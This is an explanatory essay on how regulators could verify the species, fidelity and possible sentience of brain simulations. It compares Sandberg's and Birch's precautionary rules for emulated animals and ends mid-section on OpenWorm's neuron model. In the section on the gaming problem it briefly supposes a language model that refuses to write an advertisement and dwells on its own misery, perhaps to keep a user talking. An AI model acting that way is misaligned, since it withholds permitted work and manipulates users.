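# Verifying which species and fidelity level a brain simulation has reached

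## What a regulator would have to establish about a brain simulation

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how a brain's nerve cells would behave, usually from measurements of real animals. Neuroscientists build these programs to study how circuits work and how diseases disturb them, and to run experiments that would be slow or impossible in living tissue. Basic models now cover all or nearly all the nerve cells of a millimetre-long roundworm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly, and other models cover some regions of the mouse brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported that scientists think they could reproduce the whole brain of a zebrafish or a fruit fly in three to eight years.

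Anders Sandberg, who studies future technologies, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch have each proposed a rule that would take effect as brain simulation advances. Such a rule contains a tripwire, which is a condition that triggers a duty such as notice, review or a halt. The condition might be that a program reproduces the brain of a given animal, or reproduces it in enough detail.

Suppose a laboratory tells a review board that its program "is a mouse brain", and the board must decide whether a rule on simulations of mouse brains applies. The board can't decide from that claim alone, because the laboratory could mean several things by it. It might mean that the program has as many model neurons as a mouse has, about 70 million. It might also mean that the wiring comes from a scan of a mouse, that the program's activity resembles recordings from living mice, or that a virtual mouse controlled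 by the program behaves like a mouse. A program could pass any one of these tests and fail the others, and each requires different evidence.

### Neurons, wiring maps and model neurons

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells and passes signals on, mostly at synapses, the junctions where one neuron meets another. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), a single neuron can make thousands or tens of thousands of connections. Many neurons signal in spikes, brief electrical pulses that happen either in full or not at all. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike makes the sending cell release a chemical that pushes the receiving cell towards a spike (an excitatory synapse) or away from one (an inhibitory synapse).

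A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes. By late 2025 researchers had complete maps for about ten worms, with some 300 neurons each, and for two adult fruit flies, with about 140,000 neurons in each brain. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre.

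A map does not produce any activity. To get activity, a modeller has to give every neuron a rule for turning incoming signals into outgoing ones. The usual choice for large networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which needs one line:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t), with a spike and a reset of u whenever u reaches the threshold

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons at time t, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, u_rest is the voltage of the undisturbed cell, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to u_rest. Incoming current raises the voltage, and the leak pulls it back down. If the voltage reaches the threshold, the model neuron spikes and starts again from a reset voltage. A network of these neurons, in which each spike sends a small current to the cells downstream, is a spiking model.

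This neuron model is attractive because it needs little computation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, puts the figure at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the channels that let charged particles through the membrane, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The simpler model treats the cell as a single point without branches or channels, so it cannot reproduce behavior that depends on them, such as firing in bursts.

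The equation also shows what a connectome leaves out. A map gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, but not how much current each synapse delivers, so modellers often use the count as an estimate of strength. Better scans may recover some of this information. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. The map also doesn't give τ, R or the threshold for any particular cell. Those depend on the proteins in the cell's membrane, and present connectomes trace the outlines of cells without labelling their key proteins.

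Chemical modulation is missing as well. Neurons release substances that act beyond the synapse and change how other cells respond, for seconds to hours. In the worm, researchers used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time while imaging the others, and so measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Biologists had mapped the worm's wiring more than thirty years earlier, but the map often failed to predict the paths the signals took, because neurons also signal outside their synapses.

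Two laboratories could therefore start from the same connectome and build programs that behave quite differently. If the laboratory in the example shows that it used a real mouse connectome, the board will know where the wiring came from but still know little about what the program does.

### Simulation and emulation

Modellers mostly fill in the missing values by adjusting them until the program's output resembles recordings from animals. This works up to a point, but very different values can produce much the same output, so a program may match the recordings even though its values are wrong. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, an introduction for lay readers, that a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 free values, and that the data often either don't determine them or allow several incompatible solutions.

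The vocabulary for this problem comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. On their account a simulation reproduces the outward results of a system, whatever goes on inside. An emulation gets the same results by reproducing the system's internal causal steps at some suitable level of description. (People also use "brain simulation" loosely for any computer model of a brain, as the opening paragraph above does.)

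Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a diary. The model might write new entries that the diarist's friends could not tell from real ones, which would make it a good simulation of the diarist in one narrow respect. But it would produce the entries by predicting words, and no part of it would correspond to any neuron or synapse in the diarist's brain.

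Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict version in a footnote. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and I its input. A rule f gives the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each program state is paired with exactly one brain state.

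Output is the easiest thing for a board to observe, but agreement in output does not imply that F equals f, because the similarity might be due entirely to G. To support a claim of emulation, a laboratory needs evidence about the inside of the program: where the wiring came from, which cell properties were measured, and whether neurons in the middle of a circuit behave like their living counterparts.

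Disturbing the model also helps, because there is little reason to expect a program tuned to match a set of recordings to respond correctly to an intervention they don't contain. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, proposes such a test for a simulated worm. It should respond to being poked or exposed to light as a real worm would, and its behavior should not become less realistic over time.

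A board should compare a model with the range of behaviour across many recordings or many animals, rather than demand that it match one animal spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until two histories no longer resemble each other. By the strict definition of simulation, a chaotic brain cannot be simulated. They suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original brain might have behaved as the model does.

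The phrase "at some suitable level of description" raises a further problem, because an emulation is always an emulation at some level. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum mechanics. Spiking networks are at level 4, models with explicit membrane channels and currents are at level 5, and models that add the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell are at level 6. In an informal poll of the workshop's participants, the consensus was that a human emulation would require a level somewhere from 4 to 6, though two participants thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first.

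Brain emulation rests on the assumption that details stop mattering below some level, but nobody has yet shown where that level lies. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still say the field must find out by experiment how much detail is necessary. If a laboratory calls its program an emulation without naming a level, nobody can check the claim.

### The 2025 scales and the minimal brain emulation

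The 2025 survey replaces the single word with two sets of scales. One set grades a model's output: how complex its behaviour is, from simple responses to a stimulus to complex behaviour; how much of an individual's personality appears; whether it behaves properly only in familiar situations or also in new ones; and how long it can go on learning, from seconds to years. The other set grades biological detail, from pure simulation to the fullest detail. The survey's website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*) lists what a "minimal brain emulation" must have. The table shows that list beside the two ends of each biological scale.

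| Biological detail | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons in the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Some diversity |
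| Neuron model | Unspecified | Neurons divided into compartments | Point neurons or better |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | The time scale of spikes |
| Plasticity (change in connections) | None | Full, with growth and pruning | Not on the list |
| Chemical modulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not on the list |

Under the last two rows, a program could qualify as a minimal emulation of a mouse brain even if its connections never change and it contains no chemical modulation. It is hard to see how such a program could form a lasting memory. The list also contains nothing from the output scales. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that meeting the minimum does not show that a model is accurate. The list covers a model's components, and a model with all of them may still behave nothing like the animal.

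Other definitions are more demanding. In the lay guide, Schons notes that no official definition exists and adopts a working one for a "biologically faithful" emulation. It requires neurons with several compartments, non-neural cells, the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting modulatory systems and a virtual body. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, Schons gives a shorter list that omits the body. It requires any viable emulation to have a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, accurate activity, and wiring that changes with use. Schons adds that no existing model has all of these. Since people who worked on the same survey have defined emulation in three different ways, a rule that uses the word without defining it leaves the board to choose a definition.

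Even the neuron count required for a "whole brain" model has changed. The survey set the threshold at 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain, and every current mouse model falls far short of that. Zanichelli and colleagues now give the threshold on their website as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

The change affects how an actual model is classified. The best-known model of the fruit fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has a little over 127,000 neurons by the count in Schons's guide. That is about 91% of a brain of roughly 140,000 neurons, so the model is a whole brain under the older threshold but not under the newer one. But Schons's essay describes the same model as incorporating the wiring of all 140,000 neurons, which would put it over both thresholds. A board could resolve the discrepancy in an afternoon with the model's files, but not from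 published descriptions alone.

A full neuron count also guarantees little. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics processors. No human connectome exists, so they extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one team member's brain, at a resolution about a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the real number. The model's predicted scans correlated moderately with real scans of the same person. Although the model has as many neurons as a human brain, it does not meet the minimal definition of an emulation because its wiring is a guess.

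Zanichelli and colleagues also rated existing models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions did not appear in any model. The survey's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), counts 12 landmark simulations in the comparison and describes them as strong on connectivity and limited in behavioural validation. This is roughly as expected, since the field's maps have improved faster than its recordings. But it makes a regulator's job harder, because the models are best documented on wiring, and wiring alone does not determine how a model behaves.

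### Species, fidelity and sentience

The claim that a program "is a mouse brain" combines at least three questions, and a board will run into problems if it treats an answer to one as an answer to another.

A regulator would have to establish which species the model represents. The evidence is mainly the laboratory's records of whose tissue it scanned, how many neurons it included, and where it got the remaining values. A model labelled as one species may combine data from several animals and draw on other species. The original worm connectome of 1986 is a composite of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm, a long-running volunteer project to simulate the animal, inferred others from related channels in different organisms. Even between two worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50%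 of the synaptic connections can differ.

Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success criteria separates several things that "a mouse brain" could mean. The lowest rungs are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, none of which yet counts as an emulation. The next rung is a model that produces basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. It is followed by a model with the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and then by one that resembles a particular individual more than any other. The ladder does not include models of a single region or circuit, which they call partial brain emulations.

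A regulator would separately have to establish the model's fidelity, meaning how closely its activity and behaviour match those of the living animal. Measuring fidelity requires recordings and behavioural data from real animals, including held-out recordings that the modellers did not use to build the model. Without these, a good score may show only that the modellers tuned the model to reproduce data they already had.

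A model can score highly on one measure of fidelity without including any biological detail. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial neural networks on the first half of each of their recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they did not model the biophysics of neurons or produce any behaviour. They would do respectably on a test of predicted activity, even though no one would consider them a simulated worm.

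*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, the announcement that accompanied the survey's release, calls for evaluating simulations jointly on predicted neural activity, behaviour in a body, and responses to controlled disturbances. Schons wrote in October 2025 that every brain model fails the "embodied Turing test", a test of behaviour in which an observer tries to tell the virtual animal's movements from those of a real one.

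A regulator would also have to consider whether the program could be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that a working whole-brain emulation would raise questions about moral status, and Birch uses the term "sentience candidate" for systems with enough evidence of sentience to warrant precautions. But evidence for species and fidelity is evidence of sentience only if one also accepts that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, in silicon as well as in tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly state that an emulation with a mind requires this premise.

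Sandberg and Bostrom thought that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for that premise. Someone who doubts it will reply that the success consists of matching activity and behaviour, which a program without experiences might also achieve. Sandberg and Bostrom left the criterion about minds out of their technical analysis, citing the conceptual difficulties of consciousness, and a board with only technical evidence is in much the same position. It can find that a model represents a mouse and matches mice closely, and apply whatever precaution the rule attaches to that finding, but it cannot report that it has measured sentience.

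### Firing too early and too late

A tripwire can fail in two ways. The first is to fire too early, on programs that lack whatever the rule is meant to protect or control. A threshold on the number of neurons would do this, because it would place the Fudan model, whose wiring is guessed, under the strictest rules available. Firing too early delays ordinary neuroscience and probably leads a board to treat its own alarms as a formality.

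A tripwire fires too late if a program acquires the feature that matters before it meets the tripwire's condition. Schons's faithful emulation would make a poor tripwire for this reason. A laboratory could avoid meeting that condition indefinitely by leaving out the virtual body or the pruning of connections, however closely the rest of the model matched the animal. Similarly, a rule that covered only whole brains would never apply to a partial model, even one that reproduced the circuits involved in pain in great detail.

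Tripwires that depend on measured fidelity require recordings from a living brain for comparison, and those recordings may not exist. No one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings of single neurons cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain, half of the worm's nervous system, 1 or 2% of the mouse brain and about 1% of the fly's. Schons expects that recordings of the whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if at all. Until then, a tripwire that required a program to match the activity of an entire mouse brain could not be triggered, however good the program was.

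## Two proposed rules: Sandberg's and Birch's

Sandberg and Birch both want precautions in case a program suffers, and both doubt that anyone could easily prove whether it does. Neither would make a board wait for recordings of a whole mouse brain. They differ over what evidence has to come first. Under Sandberg's rule, a laboratory that sets out to copy a rat should treat the result like a rat unless there is evidence against doing so. Under Birch's rule, the rat emulation should count as possibly sentient once it behaves like a rat in the respects that make people think real rats can suffer.

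### Sandberg's principle

Because the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain, Sandberg (2014) proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that people judge how to treat them by analogy with living animals. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes the principle that people should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it correspondingly. The word "could" keeps the demand modest, since a researcher must act as if an emulated rat might feel pain but doesn't have to believe that it does.

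Sandberg explained the idea in an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. A researcher who pinches a rat's tail will hear the rat squeal and see it run, and the rules on animal research strictly limit such treatment. Sandberg asked whether it is as bad to put on virtual reality gloves and pinch the tail of a simulated rat. The paper has a similar example with a mouse, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, in which Sandberg is concerned partly with the person, whose cruel impulse is the same in both cases. That concern would apply even to quite a crude simulation, as long as it squealed. The principle itself rests on the chance that the emulated animal is really in pain.

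The argument is roughly that if mental properties depend on a brain's causal structure, which an emulation copies, a good enough emulation of a rat has a rat's mental properties, including the capacity for pain. Nobody knows whether mental properties do depend on causal structure, and Sandberg told Live Science that there will probably never be agreement on whether software can suffer. He would rather a laboratory waste some effort treating unfeeling software as a rat than risk causing pain, on whatever scale its computers allow, by treating a suffering emulation as mere software.

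He also thinks the precautions could be easy to take. Researchers could give an emulated animal virtual painkillers better than any real drug by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. He expects reasoning alone to do little to settle whether emulations are conscious and can feel pain, and thinks relevant evidence may arrive only when someone can ask an emulated human. Laboratories would presumably have been experimenting on emulated animals for years by then, so they need a rule for animals before the question is answered.

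The duties depend on the species, because under the principle an emulation gets whatever protection the living animal has. As Ars Technica notes, an emulated worm or insect would raise little legal concern, since even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates. An emulated mouse may also get very little protection. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals researchers use most. If a board simply extended the Act to emulations, it would have to borrow duties for an emulated mouse from another law or code.

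### What a board would have to show under Sandberg's principle

The principle covers "any emulated system", which a board could read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a program is an emulation only if its causal structure matches the brain's. The board would then have to prove the match before applying the rule, which nobody can currently do for any animal. This would also be an odd reading of a precautionary rule, which is meant to apply before anyone has proof.

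The phrase makes more sense if it covers any credible attempt to copy an animal's brain, and Sandberg's interview supports this reading. He said that emulations should be treated the same as the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". His example of such evidence was a program whose internal electrical activity did not resemble the real animal's, which would suggest that the simulation "is not close at all". Activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that the program was not conscious, but he found that case more worrying because a model that can have something like a seizure is already closer to a brain.

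On this reading, the board has to establish which animal the laboratory tried to copy, and that it tried to copy the brain's internal structure as well as its outputs. Without the structure condition, a cartoon mouse in a video game would qualify. The board should be able to establish both points from the laboratory's records. The laboratory, or anyone else who wants the program exempted, then has to show that the program's activity is unlike the animal's.

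The missing recordings would therefore keep the assumption of sentience in place, whereas they would prevent a tripwire that requires a measured match from being triggered. With so few of a mouse's neurons recorded, a laboratory could show that its model was badly wrong, for example if every neuron fired at once, but it could hardly show that a plausible-looking model was subtly wrong.

Sandberg doesn't say how different the activity must be, and every existing model differs from its animal somehow. His principle also has no minimum size, though he evidently accepts some lower limit. He told Live Science that he once realised he was deleting a neural network by switching off his office computer, but decided that it was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on. Yet he has also worried about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region, because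 the regions together formed something more like an organism than much larger models did. A board could not derive a neuron-count threshold from these remarks.

### Birch's categories

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) applies a single set of categories to unresponsive patients, fetuses, animals and AI. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system, and if the evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly show it to be a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

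The condition about welfare risks requires some idea of what would hurt the program, so a vague suspicion that it might feel something is not enough. An emulated mouse would meet this condition more easily than stranger kinds of software, because people know a good deal about what harms mice.

Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as sentience candidates. He classes insect larvae and nematode worms, which include the laboratory worm *C. elegans*, as investigation priorities. Zebrafish simulations are harder to classify because the existing whole-brain models represent larvae. Birch's chapter on emulation lists zebrafish among the candidates without mentioning age, but his formal proposal covers adult vertebrates and leaves larval stages for further investigation. A board using Birch's categories would have to establish the animal's life stage as well as its species.

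Candidate status obliges people to consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't bring any particular protection. Birch wants citizens' assemblies to judge proportionality by asking whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. His separate rule for lab-grown neural tissue depends on whether there is a working brainstem or an artificial equivalent.

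### What Birch proposes for emulated animals

Birch discusses emulations using the example of OpenWorm, the volunteer project to simulate a worm. He argues that even a complete success would not have created a sentience candidate, because the worm itself is only an investigation priority. But researchers would have gone on to larger nervous systems, and he imagines an OpenDrosophila, an OpenZebrafish and an OpenMouse, which would copy animals that are already sentience candidates.

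Birch's proposal covers a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse that moves through a virtual environment or controls a robot in a real one. He says people must regard the emulation as a sentience candidate if it behaves in the ways that made the living animal a candidate. Birch grants that sentience might depend on processes too small to matter for behaviour, which such an emulation could leave out. He still thinks the risk is too serious to run, because copying everything needed for the behaviour may well copy sentience too.

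A board would therefore have to verify how the simulation was built and how it behaves. It would want to know where the wiring came from and what share of neurons the model covers. It would need to check only the behaviours that count as evidence of sentience. Birch's examples include tending a wound, learning to avoid a place where something bad happened, and trading one need off against another. Researchers can test for these in living flies and mice without recording neurons, so the data from living animals needed for Birch's rule are much easier to obtain than data on brain activity.

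The reference to neurons may understate how much detail is necessary. Birch describes a single neuron in the worm that helps it steer towards a smell. One part of the cell's long fibre tracks the head as it swings from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A model with one voltage per neuron cannot represent this computation, but it could still pass Birch's test if it produced the worm's behaviour through a different mechanism.

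Birch presents his condition as sufficient, not necessary, so it does not imply that an emulation without a body, and therefore without behaviour, is safe to ignore. His book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months with brain inflammation. Her carers presumed that she was unconscious, but she later reported that her treatment had been frightening and painful. An emulated mouse brain with no muscles to move would be in a rather similar position, and the behavioural test could not detect anything it felt.

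### When a system has learned the behaviour

Behaviour is not good evidence of feeling if something else explains it. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built robotic patients whose faces show pain when someone presses on them, so that doctors can practise using the right amount of force. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot makes one because it was programmed to, and no credible theory implies that it feels anything.

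Large language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Their training text is full of descriptions of feelings that people found believable, so a model can produce convincing ones without having any feelings. Birch imagines a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron and insists on discussing its own misery. He would count this as weak evidence of sentience at best, because the model might be pursuing another goal, such as keeping the user talking. A fish or an insect has no information about what persuades people, so when it shows several markers together, sentience may well be the best explanation.

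Birch thinks the gaming problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals, and that people should therefore take the evidence at face value, as they would for the original animal.

This exemption seems right for a program whose behaviour comes entirely from the copied wiring, but few programs meet that condition, because modellers usually also tune them to data from animals. Suppose a laboratory adjusts its mouse model using videos of injured mice until the virtual mouse guards its injured paw. The guarding then shows that the adjustment worked, but it is hardly better evidence of pain than the robot's face. Birch's statement of the problem covers both designers who know the criteria and systems that learn them, and he accepts that some systems will fall between language models and emulations.

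A board applying Birch's rule would therefore need a list of the behaviours the modellers used to build the model, and should give little weight to any marker on it. Markers that appeared without training would count for much more. For example, if insect-like programs evolved in a virtual world without data on real insects and began to tend their wounds, Birch would regard them as sentience candidates, because they could not have been copying anything.

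For language models, Birch would look beyond behaviour to internal computational features that are important in theories of consciousness. One example is a global workspace, a central store that many specialised systems compete to put information into, and which broadcasts the winning information back to them. He says nobody can yet reliably detect such features in a language model. A trained animal model might be easier to inspect if its parts correspond to known cells, but someone would still have to decide which features to look for.

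### The run-ahead principle and licensing

Under Birch's run-ahead principle, regulation of sentient AI should go further than current technology alone would justify and account for credible future developments. For brain simulation, this means deciding what to do about an emulated mouse while laboratories are still working on flies.

The principle leaves open how strict the measures should be. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch suggests that such a ban could include any neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal that is a sentience candidate. He considers a ban worth debating but leans towards something milder, partly because experiments on emulations might teach neuroscientists a great deal and eventually replace experiments on living animals.

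Under the milder option, a licensing scheme, any company that tries to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one, would have to sign up to a code of practice. Birch tentatively suggests that the code include a written rationale for the work, an independent panel to assess it, immediate publication of any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals, and openness about how many candidates the work produces and of what kinds. He wrote the proposal with the AI industry in mind, and the word "company", taken literally, would exclude the universities and nonprofit institutes that do much of the work on brain simulation. But he models the panels on the licensing of animal research, which suggests that he would not object to including these institutions.

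Birch's rule therefore has two thresholds. An attempt, or a small risk, is enough to require a licence, without any measurement of the model. Whether a particular emulation counts as a candidate is decided later, based on its behaviour.

### How the two rules would treat particular programs

Neither rule requires proof of fidelity in the full sense. Sandberg's requires a credible attempt to copy the animal, and Birch's licence requires at most the same. Only Birch's test for candidate status includes a measured match, and only in selected behaviours. The table applies the rules to five imaginary programs, using the looser reading of Sandberg's principle.

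| Program | Sandberg's principle | Birch's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete emulation of a worm | Treat it like a worm, with few restrictions | Not a sentience candidate, because the worm is only an investigation priority |
| Adult fly emulation in a virtual body, showing a fly's markers of sentience | Treat it like a fly, with few restrictions | Sentience candidate |
| The same fly emulation without a body | Treat it like a fly, with few restrictions | Status open, but a licence may be necessary |
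| Virtual mouse trained to imitate mice, with no copied wiring | Probably outside the principle | Discount the trained behaviour and look inside the program |
| Mouse emulation with activity plainly unlike a mouse's | Exempt | Candidate if the behaviour matches anyway |

Sandberg accepts many false alarms, since his rule gives an inaccurate copy of a mouse brain the benefit of the doubt until someone shows that it is inaccurate. His rule also faces an objection that Birch makes to another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who proposes giving possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch replies that where the law gives laboratory rats no protection, equal treatment gives the AI none either. In the fly rows, for example, Sandberg's principle applies to both programs at once, but it may not require anyone to do much.

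Birch's behavioural test would produce fewer false alarms than Sandberg's rule, but more misses. It could not identify a bodiless emulation as a candidate, or one whose makers left out the listed behaviours. The licence is meant to cover such cases, but it can do so only if the laboratory or the regulator recognises the risk. Birch and Sandberg also disagree about Sandberg's virtual painkillers. Birch holds that an animal may be sentient without feeling pain, so a mouse emulation with its pain signals removed could still be a candidate on other evidence, such as sophisticated learning or planning.

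### Biological naturalism and the functionalist reply

Both rules depend on the idea that software which copies a brain's organisation might also have the brain's experiences. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks this is probably wrong. His view, which he calls biological naturalism, is that consciousness depends on being alive.

Seth first argues that brains lack the clean division between software and hardware that lets the same program run on many computers. What a neuron does depends on its chemistry, energy supply and past activity, and its activity in turn changes the cell. He also thinks that the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things like heartbeat and temperature, and that emotions are how this control feels from the inside. The task extends down to single cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves from the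 materials around them. A program can represent all of this, but simulating a metabolism doesn't give the program one.

If Seth is right, adding detail to a simulation would not make it feel anything, even if it included every molecule in a mouse. A fidelity tripwire would then measure the wrong thing, since a perfect score would show only that the program predicts mice extremely well. Attention should go instead to systems made of living tissue, including lab-grown neural tissue that might not behave like any animal.

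Chomanski reports a narrower objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and the specific hardware of neurons might be essential to it. Chomanski takes this to mean that an emulation might have to copy the brain at a much finer level than single neurons. A regulator who accepted Mandelbaum's objection could keep a fidelity tripwire and demand more detail, but Seth's argument gives no reason to expect that any amount of detail in software would be enough.

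Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, so the material makes no difference if the causal pattern is the same. In their best-known argument, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replaces another, until none of the originals are left. Your behaviour never changes, including what you say about your experiences. If your experiences had vanished, they must have either disappeared suddenly, when a single neuron was replaced, or faded away while you sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. The philosopher David Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the experiences would remain. Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about* gives a version in which the replacement happens while you are unconscious, and on waking you can't tell which kind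 of neurons you have.

Seth objects that the argument presupposes that such a device is possible, which is the point in dispute. A neuron also exchanges chemicals with its surroundings, affects blood flow and maintains itself, and a device that did all this might have to be another living cell. A functionalist also needs another step to get from the argument to an emulated mouse, because the devices sit in a living body and act on real cells around them, whereas an emulation runs entirely inside a computer.

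No board will settle whether biological naturalism is true, and neither rule requires one to. Both rules apply where sentience is merely possible, so they would stop applying only for someone almost certain of biological naturalism. The view does make false alarms look more harmful, though. If emulated mice feel nothing, every experiment that moves from living mice to emulated ones prevents real suffering, so a precaution that discourages the move causes suffering. Sandberg's comparison of the two mistakes leaves out this harm.

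### Who should do the checking

Birch would give the job to independent panels like those that review animal research, with members bound to keep commercial information confidential. Chomanski is sceptical of such panels. Some researchers are very critical of how well review boards protect the people and animals in studies, and others say there are no workable criteria for measuring that protection. With licensing, whoever grants the licences may favour their own interests or the industry's, especially if emulations bring money or prestige.

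Chomanski suggests that emulated humans could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them. Emulated animals could not sign contracts or complain, so Chomanski proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for mistreatment, but also a reason to hope for it. Chomanski thinks further institutions, perhaps liability insurers, could limit that second incentive.

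Lawsuits might well improve enforcement, but a court would still have to decide whether the program was a mouse in any sense that mattered. Chomanski admits that establishing whether an animal emulation is conscious would be extremely hard, perhaps harder than for a human one. The court would need much the same evidence as Birch's panel: where the wiring came from, what data the modellers fitted the simulation to, and which behaviour appeared without fitting. An outsider bringing the case would have to get this evidence from the laboratory, so the right to sue would be of little use without Birch's rules on openness.

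## The worm model and the worm wiring that walked in a fly's body

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the lowest rung on the ladder of species, and a board might expect its simulation to be the easiest to check. The worm has only 302 neurons, laid out in much the same way in every individual. John White and colleagues finished its wiring map in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing cells by hand. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass directly between cells.

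Little regulation would depend on a simulated worm, since Birch classes the living animal only as an investigation priority. But a board would have more evidence about the worm, for its size, than about any other animal, and people have been trying to simulate it for over 25 years.

In 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. They knew the worm's wiring but not the electrical properties of its cells, so, according to Asterisk, they used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm respond as a real one would. A board that poked this worm and saw the correct response would therefore have learned only that the training had worked. The same problem recurs in later attempts.

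### What recordings of living worms cover

Besides flinching, a real worm crawls, reverses, searches for food, follows gradients of salt and temperature, learns which smells to avoid, and sleeps. To check a model's inner workings against these behaviors, a laboratory would want recordings of every neuron while the worm performs them.

As of September 2025, the best large recordings covered about half the worm's nervous system at once. In one 2023 dataset, researchers recorded around 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 images a second. The other half of the nervous system includes many of the motor neurons along the body, which drive the muscles used in crawling. Researchers can therefore compare a model's head neurons with those of living worms in some detail, but they have much less data on these motor neurons.

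Measurements of single cells are scarcer still. Biologists sort the worm's neurons into 128 classes. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026), the volunteer project's design document on testing, lists about seven classes with electrical recordings or calcium imaging detailed enough to check a model cell. For the rest, the project proposes to compare each model cell with the genes the real cell expresses. For example, a model neuron with a large calcium current would fail if the living neuron made no calcium channels. This test would catch gross errors, but two quite different model cells could both pass.

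### OpenWorm and the source of the rhythm

Most worm neurons don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the signal they send rises and falls with it. The leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with its threshold and reset, is therefore unsuitable for them, and OpenWorm's default model adds up the currents flowing into each cell instead:

C · dV/dt = I_channels + I_syn + I_gap + I_ext

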